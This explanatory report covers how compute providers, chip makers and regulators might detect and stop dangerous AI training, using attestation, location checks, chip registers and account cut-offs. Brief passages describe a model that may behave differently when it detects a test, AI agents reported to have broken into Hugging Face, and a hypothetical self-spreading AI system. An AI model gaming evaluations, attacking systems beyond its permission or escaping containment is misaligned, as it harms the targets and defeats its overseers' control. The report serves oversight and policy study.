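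*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly released language model, describes a typical arrangement in which the developers used 20 machines to generate attempts and 8 to train a 32-billion-parameter model on them. The training machines spent 75% of their time waiting for the others. Taking this waiting into account, the developers estimate that they used about five times as much compute for inference as for training, and about 14 times as much in another case.

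A provider that classified these machines one by one would probably label 20 of them as inference. If it counted only the other 8 towards a training threshold, it would leave out more than two-thirds of the machines working on the project. It might also misclassify the 8, because chips that wait three-quarters of the time don't show the constant high utilisation that Heim and colleagues (2024) expected of frontier training.

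A provider that looks at the whole cluster has a better chance. The training machines have to send updated weights to the machines making the attempts, so there should be large, regular transfers between the two groups. The attempts also stay inside the cluster, while a public service sends its answers to users. If a group of machines generates text around the clock, sends almost none of it out of the cluster and keeps receiving new weights, it is probably doing reinforcement learning. However, none of the studies described above tested this on a real cluster.

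Lawmakers also have to decide what counts toward the threshold. If it covers everything a developer does to produce a model, the attempts belong in the total, and the provider can add up all the machines that take part. If it covers only the steps that change the weights, the provider has to separate two activities that alternate every few minutes. The broader definition would be much easier to check and would include more of the computing that makes the model capable.

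Developers can also get better answers from a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each question. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that, partly for this reason, the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation. A provider could then classify every workload correctly and still miss part of what makes a system dangerous.

### Checking what the customer says

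A provider can save a lot of work by asking a customer that rents a large cluster what it plans to do with it. The provider then only has to check whether the measurements fit the customer's account, rather than identify the work from the measurements alone.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which is about checking promises between states, separates two questions that are also useful here. The first is whether the declared work is what the customer claims, and the second is whether there is any undeclared work. A provider is particularly well placed to answer the second because it knows how many chips the customer has.

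Suppose a customer rents 50,000 chips and declares that 30,000 will run a chatbot and 20,000 will run small experiments. For the first month, the measurements match the declaration. The larger group exchanges data with the internet all day, and its power draw follows the number of users. Then user traffic drops sharply, and 40,000 chips start working in step on a single job. After 60 days they could have performed about 7 × 10^25 operations at 34% utilisation, and at that rate they would pass 10^26 less than a month later.

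The provider should ask about this well before then. The customer may have a good explanation, such as a change of plan or a large batch of tests on a finished model, and could show its job records to the provider or an independent expert. If it admits it has begun training, it can correct its declaration and notify the regulator. If it insists it is still running a chatbot, the provider has a specific false statement to report, which is far more useful to an investigator than a classifier score.

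Declarations also help with honest customers. A company that tells the provider in advance about a month of batch inference is less likely to set off an alarm, and the provider can use its recording of the workload to improve its classifier. But the provider may get used to accepting explanations, especially from a customer it doesn't want to lose, so it should check some declarations even when nothing looks wrong.

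A provider can't use usage data to confirm everything a customer might declare. Two training runs could use the same number of chips, draw the same power and generate the same traffic, yet one could produce a harmless translation program and the other a model that helps people make weapons. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also notes that tamper-proof meters for power and network traffic cannot reveal anything about the content of the computation. To check which data a developer used, or whether it ran a required safety test, the provider would have to read the code and data or get proof from features built into the chips.

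## What can the chip maker add?

A chip maker can build a secret key into each chip. The chip can use the key to sign statements about which chip it is and what software it is running. The time a signed reply takes to arrive also limits how far away the chip can be. A regulator who trusts the maker can check these statements without having to trust the provider or the customer.

### How a chip proves what it is running

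Confidential computing runs a customer's program in a protected part of the machine called an enclave. The hardware encrypts whatever leaves the enclave, so a technician who copies the data can't read it. Before sending anything secret, the customer needs to know that the enclave is genuine and is running the right program. The hardware confirms both in a signed report called an attestation.

Suppose a regulator wants to confirm that a distant machine is running a particular program. When the machine loads the program, the hardware calculates the program's hash, a short string of digits that would be different if anyone changed a single character of the program. Engineers call this hash the measurement. The regulator sends the machine a random number. The hardware puts the number and the measurement into a report and signs the report with its secret key.

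The regulator then checks the maker's certificate, which shows that the signature came from a genuine chip, and the random number, which shows that the report isn't a copy of an old one. If the measurement matches the hash the regulator expected, the machine has loaded the right program.

The regulator doesn't have to see the code, but somebody has to read it, because a hash doesn't reveal what a program does. If the code is public, anyone can calculate its hash and compare. If it is private, an auditor both sides trust can read it once and confirm the hash.

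### Proving that a test took place

A developer may not want to give an outside evaluator its model's weights, and the evaluator may not want to show the developer the test questions, in case the developer trains the model on them. With an enclave, each side can encrypt its files so that only the agreed testing program can open them. The program puts the questions to the model and marks the answers. The enclave then signs a statement containing the score and the hashes of the model, the questions and the program.

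The regulator learns that a model with a particular hash got a particular score. If the machines that serve the public later report the same hash, the public is using the model that the evaluator tested. Even a small amount of further training would change the hash.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype of such a system in *Attestable Audits* and ran standard tests on openly released Llama 3.1 models. A frontier model spread over many chips would be harder to test this way. The signature also can't show that the test was a good one. A developer could test 20 versions of a model and submit only the best score, or the model might behave differently when it detects a test.

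### Proving how much compute a job used

An enclave could also run a small accounting program that counts a training job's operations. When the job ends, the program would sign the total and the hashes of the initial and final weights. The regulator needs the initial hash because a developer could otherwise train a model for three months, load it into a new job for the last week, and report only that week.

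The regulator still needs the provider's own records, because a chip with the accounting program switched off signs nothing and its use would be missing from the signed totals. Suppose the provider's records show that a customer had 20,000 chips for 30 days, or 600,000 chip-days, but the signed totals account for only 540,000. The missing 60,000 chip-days are equivalent to 2,000 chips for all 30 days.

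Nobody seems to have published a demonstration of this on a frontier-scale training run. The provider would also have to insist on the accounting program before the job began, because confidential computing hides the customer's work from the provider too.

### Speed and security

In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), Zhu, Yin and colleagues found that protecting a single chip with confidential computing slowed most typical language-model queries by less than 7%, and large models hardly at all. Most of the delay came from moving data between the GPU and the server's main processor.

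Using enclaves can make training on several chips much slower, because the chips have to encrypt and decrypt the results they exchange at every step. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that with four GPUs, each step took about eight times as long on average, and more than 40 times as long for the worst-affected model. No developer would accept that on a $100 million run. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips encrypt traffic between GPUs in hardware, and the company claims they run at nearly full speed. If independent tests on large clusters confirm this, the slowdown will no longer be a strong argument against using enclaves for training.

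Security is a harder problem to solve. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail on the protected modes of Intel and AMD processors. They attached equipment costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory and extracted the keys that sign attestation reports. With such a key, an attacker can make an unprotected machine appear protected. The researchers showed that this also undermines Nvidia's GPU protection, which depends on the processor next to the GPU.

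The attack requires physical access to the server, and Intel and AMD don't claim to protect against that. A customer who rents machines remotely can't attach anything to the machines' memory, so attestation is fairly good evidence about a customer when the provider is honest. It is weaker evidence about the provider itself, and weakest about a developer that owns its data centre and can take a server apart in private. A regulator that didn't trust the owner would also need seals, cameras or surprise inspections.

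Flaws in a chip's software are easier to deal with. The maker can issue an update, and the regulator can refuse attestation reports from chips without it, since each report identifies the software version the chip is running.

### How signal delay limits distance

Export controls depend on where a chip is, and a signed reply can help to establish this as well. A trusted server sends the chip a random number and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, or 200 km in optical fibre. The signal has to go there and back, so

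greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2.

Suppose the trusted server is in Singapore and a company says its chips are in Johor, the neighbouring Malaysian state. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km from the server. A signal would need more than 13 milliseconds to get there and back at the speed of light, and about 20 through fibre.

| Round trip | Farthest possible, at the speed of light | Farthest possible, through fibre | Could the chip be in Hainan? |
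|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 300 km | 200 km | No |
| 10 ms | 1,500 km | 1,000 km | No |
| 15 ms | 2,250 km | 1,500 km | Only over a link faster than fibre |
| 30 ms | 4,500 km | 3,000 km | Yes |

Cables rarely run straight and the chip needs time to sign, so the true distance is usually well below the limit. Whoever holds the chip can make it seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem nearer.

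A slow reply therefore proves very little. The chip in the last row might be in Hainan, or in Johor on a congested network. The operator can repeat the test and use the fastest reply, and servers in several cities can narrow the area further. The method works best for chips far from the places a government worries about. It would help much less with a chip in northern Vietnam, where a 200 km distance limit could include part of China.

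A fast reply proves only that the chip was nearby at that moment. The owner could ship it to China the next day, and it would stop replying. The test also can't show who is using the chip, since a customer in Shanghai can rent a machine in Johor without moving any hardware.

It could still have helped in a case the US Justice Department brought in March 2026. Prosecutors allege that an intermediary in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. About $510 million worth allegedly went to China within a few weeks, and the smugglers used replica servers to fool inspectors, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). A replica has no secret key, so it can't sign a reply. The smugglers could have connected it to the real chip in China and passed the question on, but the distance would have delayed the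 answer. They could have avoided that delay by extracting the chip's key and answering from a cheap computer near the server.

### What Nvidia now asks of its customers

Nvidia released its Fleet Intelligence software in May 2026, mainly to help operators run large clusters. A small program that the operator installs on each server sends readings such as chip utilisation, power draw, temperature and memory errors to an Nvidia cloud service. The service can also check that the chips are running approved firmware, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA представила платформу Fleet Intelligence для мониторинга парка ИИ-ускорителей*. Exame cites an earlier Reuters report that the time a chip took to communicate with Nvidia's servers could indicate which country the chip was in.

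Fleet Intelligence covers Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that cryptographic attestation is available only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The H100 is a Hopper chip, so the readings it sends have less protection against forgery. The older A100 is not listed as covered by Fleet Intelligence.

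In early November 2026 Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to join Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners. Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require all neoclouds outside the United States to use the Fleet Intelligence software, according to Martin (2026), *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*.

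The software is meant to let customers show US export officials which chips they have and where. Nvidia also plans to inspect sites in person after delivery, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia has announced no penalties for companies that refuse. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer, so a diverted chip might go unnoticed until somebody asked about it.

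The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs so far. For comparison, by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers alone, though none had shipped. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) describe the licensing records behind the 880,000 figure in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

A smuggler can also leave the software off, though operators sometimes reveal their chips by accident. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026) mentions an October report that linked 32 restricted Nvidia B300 GPUs to China Telecom through an exposed monitoring tool.

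Nvidia could learn a good deal about its honest customers from the same data. It might be able to distinguish training from inference across many competing cloud companies, none of which can see the others' machines.

### The 51% condition

In November 2026 the Financial Times, citing five sources, reported that Nvidia was also telling data-centre partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers. The condition applied only to future contracts, according to Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report. The Vanguard USA adds that Nvidia's sales staff reportedly told operators worldwide about the condition by word of mouth, and that Nvidia has not published it in writing.

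A percentage is a poor way to limit how much compute Chinese developers can use. If Nvidia measured the share by chips, a provider with 100,000 H100s could rent 49,000 of them to one Chinese laboratory, well above the roughly 38,000 that could perform 10^26 operations in 90 days. The provider could also rent more chips to Chinese customers whenever its other business grew. The Commerce Department's November rule avoids this problem by setting a fixed quantity of computing power above which the supplier needs a licence.

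An unwritten condition is also hard to enforce fairly. Partners don't know whether Nvidia counts revenue, chips or hours of use, or whether it will treat a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary as Chinese.

Nvidia can put pressure on a partner mainly by refusing to sell it more chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December that Megaspeed, the Singapore-based cloud company under investigation, had blocked some inspections of its shipments. Nvidia's general counsel then put the company on a no-sale list, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). The listing did not affect the chips Megaspeed already had. Only weeks before his testimony, Huang had said that Nvidia had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's GPUs.

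### A register of chips

Nvidia knows which company it sold a chip to, but may not hear about later sales. Huang told the senators that some chips had reached China through "our customers' customers' customer", though he said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled any.

Sastry and colleagues suggest an international register of AI chips to fill this gap. The maker would enter each chip's identity when it left the factory, and each buyer who resold a chip would have to record the sale, much as car owners do. Owners would also report chips that broke or were scrapped, so that a smuggler couldn't easily write off working chips as losses.

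With a register, inspectors don't need to check every chip. They can choose some at random and ask the owner to produce them. If a share f of the registered chips is missing and the inspectors ask for n of them, the chance of discovering at least one gap is approximately

1 − (1 − f)^n.

Suppose a company has 10,000 registered chips and has secretly sold 500, or 5%. Inspectors who ask for 60 chips have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If the company has sold only 100, they need to ask for about 300 for the same chance. Each chip should sign a fresh random number during the check, so the owner can't substitute a replica or show the same chip twice.

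The inspectors have to choose the chips themselves and give very little warning. An owner with two weeks' notice could borrow chips from another company to replace any that were missing. If the inspectors visited both companies on the same day, one of the companies would not have enough chips.

A register would also help compute providers. A cloud company that buys used servers, or rents space to someone who owns them, could check whether the chips had disappeared from another company's stock. But the register would depend on every maker taking part, and it would not include chips that someone had secretly ordered from a factory under a false description.

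### What a foundry has to find out

The foundry that makes the chip is in the best position to notice such an order. US rules restrict chips above certain levels of performance, but a foundry may not know how fast a chip will be. Its contract with the designer may forbid it from examining the design file, and performance is hard to work out from the file anyway.

From 2023, US guidance treated it as a warning sign if a product had more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, a fast kind of memory that AI chips use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why this wasn't enough. Some chips with fewer transistors also exceed the performance limits, and foundries had no guidance on those. A customer could also order a piece of silicon just below the transistor threshold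 and have another company complete the product. For example, a packaging company could combine two pieces with 45 billion transistors each into a product with 90 billion.

The bureau's January 2025 rule reversed the presumption. If a chip is made with a sufficiently advanced manufacturing process, the foundry must now assume that it is a restricted AI chip unless there is good evidence otherwise. The evidence can come from a designer or packaging company that the bureau has approved. Other designers can qualify as "authorized" by meeting set criteria. The bureau preferred to rely on the manufacturing process, which the foundry already knows, and the number of transistors, which the foundry can confirm with the packaging company.

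The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline for designers to apply from 13 April to 31 December 2026, partly to give the bureau more time to process applications. Applicants may then count as authorised for 180 days.

In November 2026 the bureau gave foundries fewer ways to overcome the presumption, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Designers headquartered outside Taiwan and certain allied countries can no longer count as authorised and now need full approval. This particularly affects companies in Israel, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

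A foundry can examine the chips it makes, whereas a bank often has to take a corporate customer's word for who owns the company. A designer can lie to the foundry about what a chip is for, but not about how it is made, because the foundry runs that process itself.

### The Chip Security Act

Most of Nvidia's current checks are its own conditions of sale, which it could drop when public attention fades. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make some of them legal requirements. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026.

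Under that version, the Commerce Department would have a year after the bill became law to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips going abroad. As far as practicable, the mechanism would have to show reliably whether anyone had illegally diverted a chip. The definition, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures. The department could choose periodic inspections or inventories instead of signals that reveal a chip's location.

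Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects that "periodic" inspections don't have to be random, so an owner could prepare for them. The alleged use of replica servers suggests she is right to worry. The committee's version also refers to techniques feasible on the day the bill becomes law, which could encourage companies to argue that better methods weren't ready in time.

Chip makers would also have to report credible information about diverted chips, and the Commerce Department would study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. A maker that monitored its chips more closely would then have more to report.

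The bill had not become law by the start of December 2026. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers were negotiating whether to add its provisions to the annual defence bill, and that the House leaders of both parties supported including chip restrictions. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the proposed chip measures would pass at up to 65%.

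The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that they could do the tracking. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Even without his account, the objection looks weaker now that Nvidia has released its own software, in May, and begun requiring some customers to use it. That software depends on the operator's cooperation, though, and nobody has shown that it would work against a determined smuggler.

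### Would it create a back door?

A foreign buyer may reasonably worry that if a chip can report its location to an American company, such a company could also send it commands. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chip. Nvidia says its GPUs contain no remote off switch or built-in tracker, according to Exame.

A location check only requires the chip to sign a random number, so it needs no off switch and gives the person asking no control over the chip. Fleet Intelligence's program can read data but not change how the chips work, and Nvidia has published the program's code so that operators can examine it. An operator could also keep its usage data private by letting the program send only the signed reply.

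The buyer still has to trust the firmware, which Nvidia writes and can update. Publishing the server program's code doesn't reveal what the firmware does. Buyers had to trust the firmware before anyone proposed location checks, but a legal duty to add security features might make foreign governments more suspicious. Independent laboratories could examine the firmware for those governments if Nvidia allowed it.

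### Would American companies lose sales?

A former congressman argues against the bill in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). In 1998 he voted to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of US restrictions. He fears that chip buyers will also turn away from American products, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

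Huawei's growth at home is weak evidence against tracking chips elsewhere. US controls already keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, and Beijing has banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres. This gives Huawei a protected home market, which The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* describes as the strongest argument against export controls. But that argument is mainly about whether to sell to China, while the Chip Security Act is about checking that a chip sold to Malaysia stays there.

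The satellite example is more relevant to those other buyers. A location check should cost much less than an export licence and cause little delay, so it is a weaker reason to change suppliers. Most buyers also currently have few good alternatives to American chips. If Huawei began exporting many chips, some buyers might prefer a supplier that required fewer checks, and the US government would know less about their data centres than it does now.

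## What can a provider do when a customer breaks the rules?

Nvidia could stop selling chips to Megaspeed but could not take back the ones it had already sold. A compute provider has more power over its customers because it can cut off access to its chips in the middle of a job.

### From a question to a closed account

Heim and colleagues mention several ways for a provider to act against a customer. The table lists them by severity, starting with the mildest, a request for an explanation.

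| Step | When a provider might take it | What it has to know | Cost to an innocent customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for an explanation | A customer that declared a chatbot seems to be training a model | That the usage doesn't fit the declaration | Staff time |
| Withhold capacity | A developer wants 20,000 chips but hasn't shown a required permit | Whether the permit exists | A late start |
| Slow the work | A regulator needs time to look into a suspicious job | Which machines are doing the job | A longer training run or a slower service |
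| Pause the work | A training run passes the amount of compute its permit allows | Which machines to stop, and the running total | Idle time, or an outage for the public |
| Close the account | The government puts the customer on the Entity List | Who the customer is | Everything it runs with that provider |

Withholding capacity is the easiest step to defend, because the work hasn't started and the provider only has to check for a permit. A permit could also limit how much computation a run may use. Suppose a regulator approves a run of up to 5 × 10^25 operations, which would take the 20,000-chip cluster in the earlier examples about 72 days. The provider could tell the developer at the start that the machines will stop at that point unless the regulator extends the permit.

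A provider can slow a job by taking back some of the chips. If a customer using 20,000 chips loses three-quarters of them with 40 days of training left, the remaining work will take about 160 days, assuming the customer's software can run on 5,000 chips.

Developers save copies of a model regularly during training, so they can restart a paused run from the latest copy and lose mainly time. But at an illustrative price of $2 per chip per hour, 20,000 idle chips cost $960,000 a day. Pausing a model in service is more drastic, because its users lose it immediately and some may depend on it.

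The provider can report the customer to the authorities at any stage, and this can be the only action it takes. Questioning the customer is the mildest step if the customer is honest, but it warns a dishonest one, who could then copy the model and leave. If the provider suspects deliberate deception, it may be better to report first and let the authorities decide whether to alert the customer. Heim and colleagues also mention fines, though a private company could impose them only if a contract or the law allowed it.

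### Why it is hard to stop one model

A provider can close an account by disabling the customer's logins, or by using the software that divides its servers between customers to shut down that customer's share. Some customers rent whole servers and control all the software on them, but the provider can still cut off their network connection or power. Confidential computing doesn't prevent a cut-off either, because the provider doesn't have to read a program to stop it. Heim and colleagues rate this kind of enforcement as highly feasible and note that providers already use it widely.

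Stopping a particular model is much harder. Suppose a developer runs six models on 500 rented servers, and a regulator withdraws its approval of one model and orders the provider to stop it without affecting the other five. The provider can see that all 500 servers are running inference, but not which model each one is running. It can switch them all off, which also stops the five lawful models, or ask the developer which servers to stop and trust the answer. The developer could restart the banned model on another server the next day. Heim and colleagues conclude that providers can't currently enforce rules on individual models without seeing the customer's code or data, though further technical work might change that.

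Chips that can sign a model's hash might help a provider enforce the rules. A list of banned hashes would be nearly useless, since even a little further training changes the hash. A list of approved hashes would be harder to get around, because the provider would refuse to run anything else. But developers constantly create new versions of a model during research, so an approved list would suit machines that run models for the public much better than machines used for experiments.

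Providers sell storage, computing and AI tools as separate services, and can withdraw some of them from a customer while leaving the rest. This option falls between closing a whole account and stopping one model, and Amazon and Microsoft have both used it. None of the cases below involved training a frontier model, but they give some idea of how providers behave when they cut off a customer.

### Parler

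By late 2020 the social network Parler had become popular with supporters of Donald Trump. It ran on Amazon Web Services (AWS), whose terms prohibited harmful content. According to AWS's *Opposition to Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2021), AWS heard in mid-November 2020 that Parler was hosting threats of violence. It sent Parler two examples and asked how Parler dealt with such posts, then reported more than 100 others over the next seven weeks.

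On 6 January 2021 Trump supporters stormed the US Capitol. AWS spoke to Parler's executives over the following days and learned that the company had a backlog of 26,000 reported posts, which it planned to handle almost entirely with volunteers. On 9 January AWS gave Parler about a day's notice that it would suspend service, and the site went offline the next night.

AWS had unusually good evidence, because it could read the posts without looking at anyone's private files. In court, Parler did not deny that at least some of the posts broke AWS's rules, but it disputed that AWS had warned it properly. Parler's chief executive, John Matze, swore in *Declaration of John Matze Jr. In Support* (2021) that AWS had given no sign before 8 January that it considered Parler's moderation a breach of contract. Both accounts could be true, since a provider can forward a hundred bad posts to a customer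 without telling it that its account is at risk.

Parler sued on 11 January and argued that its contract gave it 30 days to correct a breach. The judge pointed out that the next clause let AWS suspend or terminate the service immediately if Parler broke the agreement. On 21 January, she refused to make AWS restore the site while the case continued (US District Court for the Western District of Washington, *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2021). She also rejected any suggestion that the public interest favoured making AWS host such content, according to Legal IT Insider's *Judge denies Parler’s request for reinstatement by Amazon Web Services*.

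Matze had told users that Parler would be back within 12 hours. Rosenblatt (2021), in *Parler loses early legal battle to get its Trump-friendly social network back*, reported that on the day of the ruling it had only a bare-bones website, which relied on a Russian-owned service. Amazon Web Services (AWS) had promised to preserve Parler's data and help it move. AWS later stressed in a letter to a US senator that it had never closed the account and had suspended only the services that made the site public, though this still left users unable to reach the network.

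### Nayara Energy

Nayara Energy owns a refinery with about 8% of India's refining capacity. The Russian oil company Rosneft holds 49.13% of its shares. On 18 July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara, and by 28 July Microsoft had cut off Nayara's email and other services. Rediff's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara* (2025) reports that Nayara complained it had received no notice and couldn't access its own data.

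Microsoft knew who the customer was and didn't need to investigate what it had done, though the law was uncertain. Bar and Bench, an Indian legal news site, reported that Microsoft acted to comply with the EU sanctions. But Microsoft is an American company that had supplied Nayara through an Indian subsidiary, and Nayara argued that neither US nor Indian law required Microsoft to stop.

In *Nayara Energy Limited versus Microsoft Corporation (India) Pvt. Ltd* (2025), a Delhi High Court judge heard Nayara's lawyers on 28 July and gave Microsoft two days to respond. Microsoft restored the services on the morning of the next hearing and said it was talking to the EU about keeping them running. The court left both sides' arguments open and did not decide whether Microsoft had made a legal mistake, although Nayara announced that the court had closed the case in its favour. A week later the court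 allowed Nayara to send Microsoft any remaining complaints and required Microsoft to address them.

The refinery reduced its operations that month. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes the cut to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts after the sanctions, so the loss of email probably didn't cause it.

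### An Israeli military unit

In August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli intelligence unit, Unit 8200, was using Microsoft's cloud to store phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms prohibit this use, and the company began a review. The reviewers examined Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and messages. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had not looked at the customer's content.

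Microsoft found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including records of the Israeli defence ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. The company disabled particular subscriptions but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. Its review was still open when Smith wrote.

Billing records can show how much a customer has stored and where, but not whether the files are recordings of civilians' phone calls. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. A provider that suspected a customer of training a dangerous model would have the same difficulty, and might also need journalists or insiders to provide the decisive evidence.

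The cut-off may not have interrupted the surveillance. Unit 8200 planned to transfer the data to AWS and appears to have moved it out of the Netherlands within days of the article, according to press reports reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented.

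An AI developer could leave even faster, because on a good connection it can copy a large model in a few hours, well within the day's notice that Parler received. If a cut-off is meant to contain a dangerous model, the provider has to block large outgoing transfers before it notifies the customer. It also has to keep the files intact in case the customer turns out to be innocent.

### How sure does the provider have to be?

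A provider that acts on weak evidence will stop many innocent customers, and one that waits for certainty will often act too late. The right standard depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the customer has broken the rules, H the harm that a justified pause prevents, and L the loss that an unjustified one causes. Pausing the work does more good than harm on average if

p × H > (1 − p) × L.

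In the earlier example, the classifier was right 95% of the time, but only about 16% of its alarms were correct. A pause based on such an alarm alone would be worthwhile only if H were more than about five times L. After the provider used billing records to rule out customers with too few chips, about 86% of the remaining alarms were correct, so a pause would be worthwhile even if H were only a fifth of L.

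The provider rarely knows H. A developer that forgot to notify the regulator about a harmless model has broken the law, but pausing its run would prevent very little harm. L is easier to estimate and rises with each step. A sensible rule would therefore let a provider ask questions on slight suspicion, pause a run only for something like a false declaration, and reserve closure for a proven violation or an official order.

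### Who decides, and how fast?

In the Parler case, AWS wrote the rules, collected the evidence and decided whether Parler had broken them. Its policy banned anything "otherwise objectionable", and a customer that agrees to such broad terms will struggle to win a claim for breach of contract. The judge considered whether AWS had probably broken its contract, conspired with Twitter or interfered unlawfully with Parler's business. Parler also complained that AWS had not acted against Twitter over similar posts, but the judge rejected the comparison because AWS did not host Twitter's feed.

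Heim and colleagues want the government to set formal rules on when developers may use compute at a particular scale, open official channels to providers, and define who has authority to do what. They also call for a process for appeals and corrective action. When they wrote, no US authority explicitly required a provider to stop a foreign customer from training a model that somebody might later misuse, and existing powers didn't cover risks from domestic models.

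An official decision also gives the customer more legal protection. The judge in Parler's case noted that First Amendment rights apply against the government, not private companies. If officials instead quietly pressed providers to act under the providers' own terms of service, customers would find it harder to challenge those officials.

Regulators have time to decide on most training runs. The 20,000-chip cluster would need about 145 days to reach 10^26 operations, so the run would advance by only about 2% if a regulator took three days to study the evidence. A provider could be allowed to pause work on its own authority for those three days, after which the customer could resume unless the regulator had ordered otherwise. This limit would prevent a pause from becoming permanent because the provider neglected to review it.

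Appeals also have to be quick. Parler waited ten days for a ruling on temporary relief, while Nayara waited two days for its second hearing. In the example, idle chips cost the developer $960,000 a day, so a ten-day wait would cost it $9.6 million. A specialised tribunal might be faster than an ordinary court and could examine confidential technical evidence that the developer would not want competitors to see.

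### Who pays for a mistake?

Under a contract like Parler's, the customer bears most of the loss if the provider can show a breach. That seems unfair if the customer later proves it did nothing wrong. But a provider that had to pay for every wrongful pause would hesitate to act against a large developer, whose losses could be enormous. If the law protected providers from all claims and also fined them for failing to catch violations, they would stop customers too readily, much as banks drop customers who might get them into trouble.

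One solution is to protect a provider that acts in good faith and have the government compensate customers for official mistakes. Existing law already provides some of this protection. The judge in Parler's case explained that, under Washington state law, a company that exercises its legal rights in good faith does not improperly interfere with another's business. A statute could make the protection clearer by granting it only if the provider follows a published procedure, tells the regulator at once, preserves the customer's data and ends the pause on time.

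The protection shouldn't cover a provider that uses enforcement against a competitor. Parler accused AWS of cutting it off to help Twitter, and the judge found very little evidence for this. The same accusation would be more plausible from an AI developer whose provider sells a rival model.

National immunity also has limits. A European law could protect a provider from lawsuits in Europe for obeying EU sanctions, but it wouldn't bind Indian courts. Unless governments agree on whose orders take priority, a provider with customers around the world may be unable to obey one country's law without breaking another's.

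### When the developer has lost control

A customer's AI agents might break the rules, rather than the customer itself. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in an attack that lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, the company found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were the likely attackers, and moved to contain them.

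A compute provider would probably not have recognised the attack from usage data. It would have seen a customer running many copies of a model and exchanging data with Hugging Face, where AI developers download models every day. A provider is more likely to help after somebody else has traced an attack to its machines. It could then block the machines' outgoing connections without switching them off, which would contain the agents and preserve the evidence.

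Heim and colleagues give the example of an AI system that spreads like a computer worm. Closing the original customer's account would not stop copies that had already reached other accounts or providers, and each provider would have to find the model among its customers' workloads. A three-day review would be far too slow, since the attack on Hugging Face lasted about that long. In such an emergency, providers would need staff on duty around the clock who could verify a request from a victim or a developer and cut a machine's connections within minutes.

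## What does the law require of compute providers today?

No US law appears to require compute providers to keep such a team on duty, or even to watch for dangerous training runs. The main federal rule on renting out AI chips is an export control that took effect on 19 November 2026. It restricts what data centres outside the United States can rent to companies from China and other countries under US arms embargoes. Governments have tried to give providers broader duties, but most of those attempts ended before any provider had to comply.

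### From hackers to AI developers

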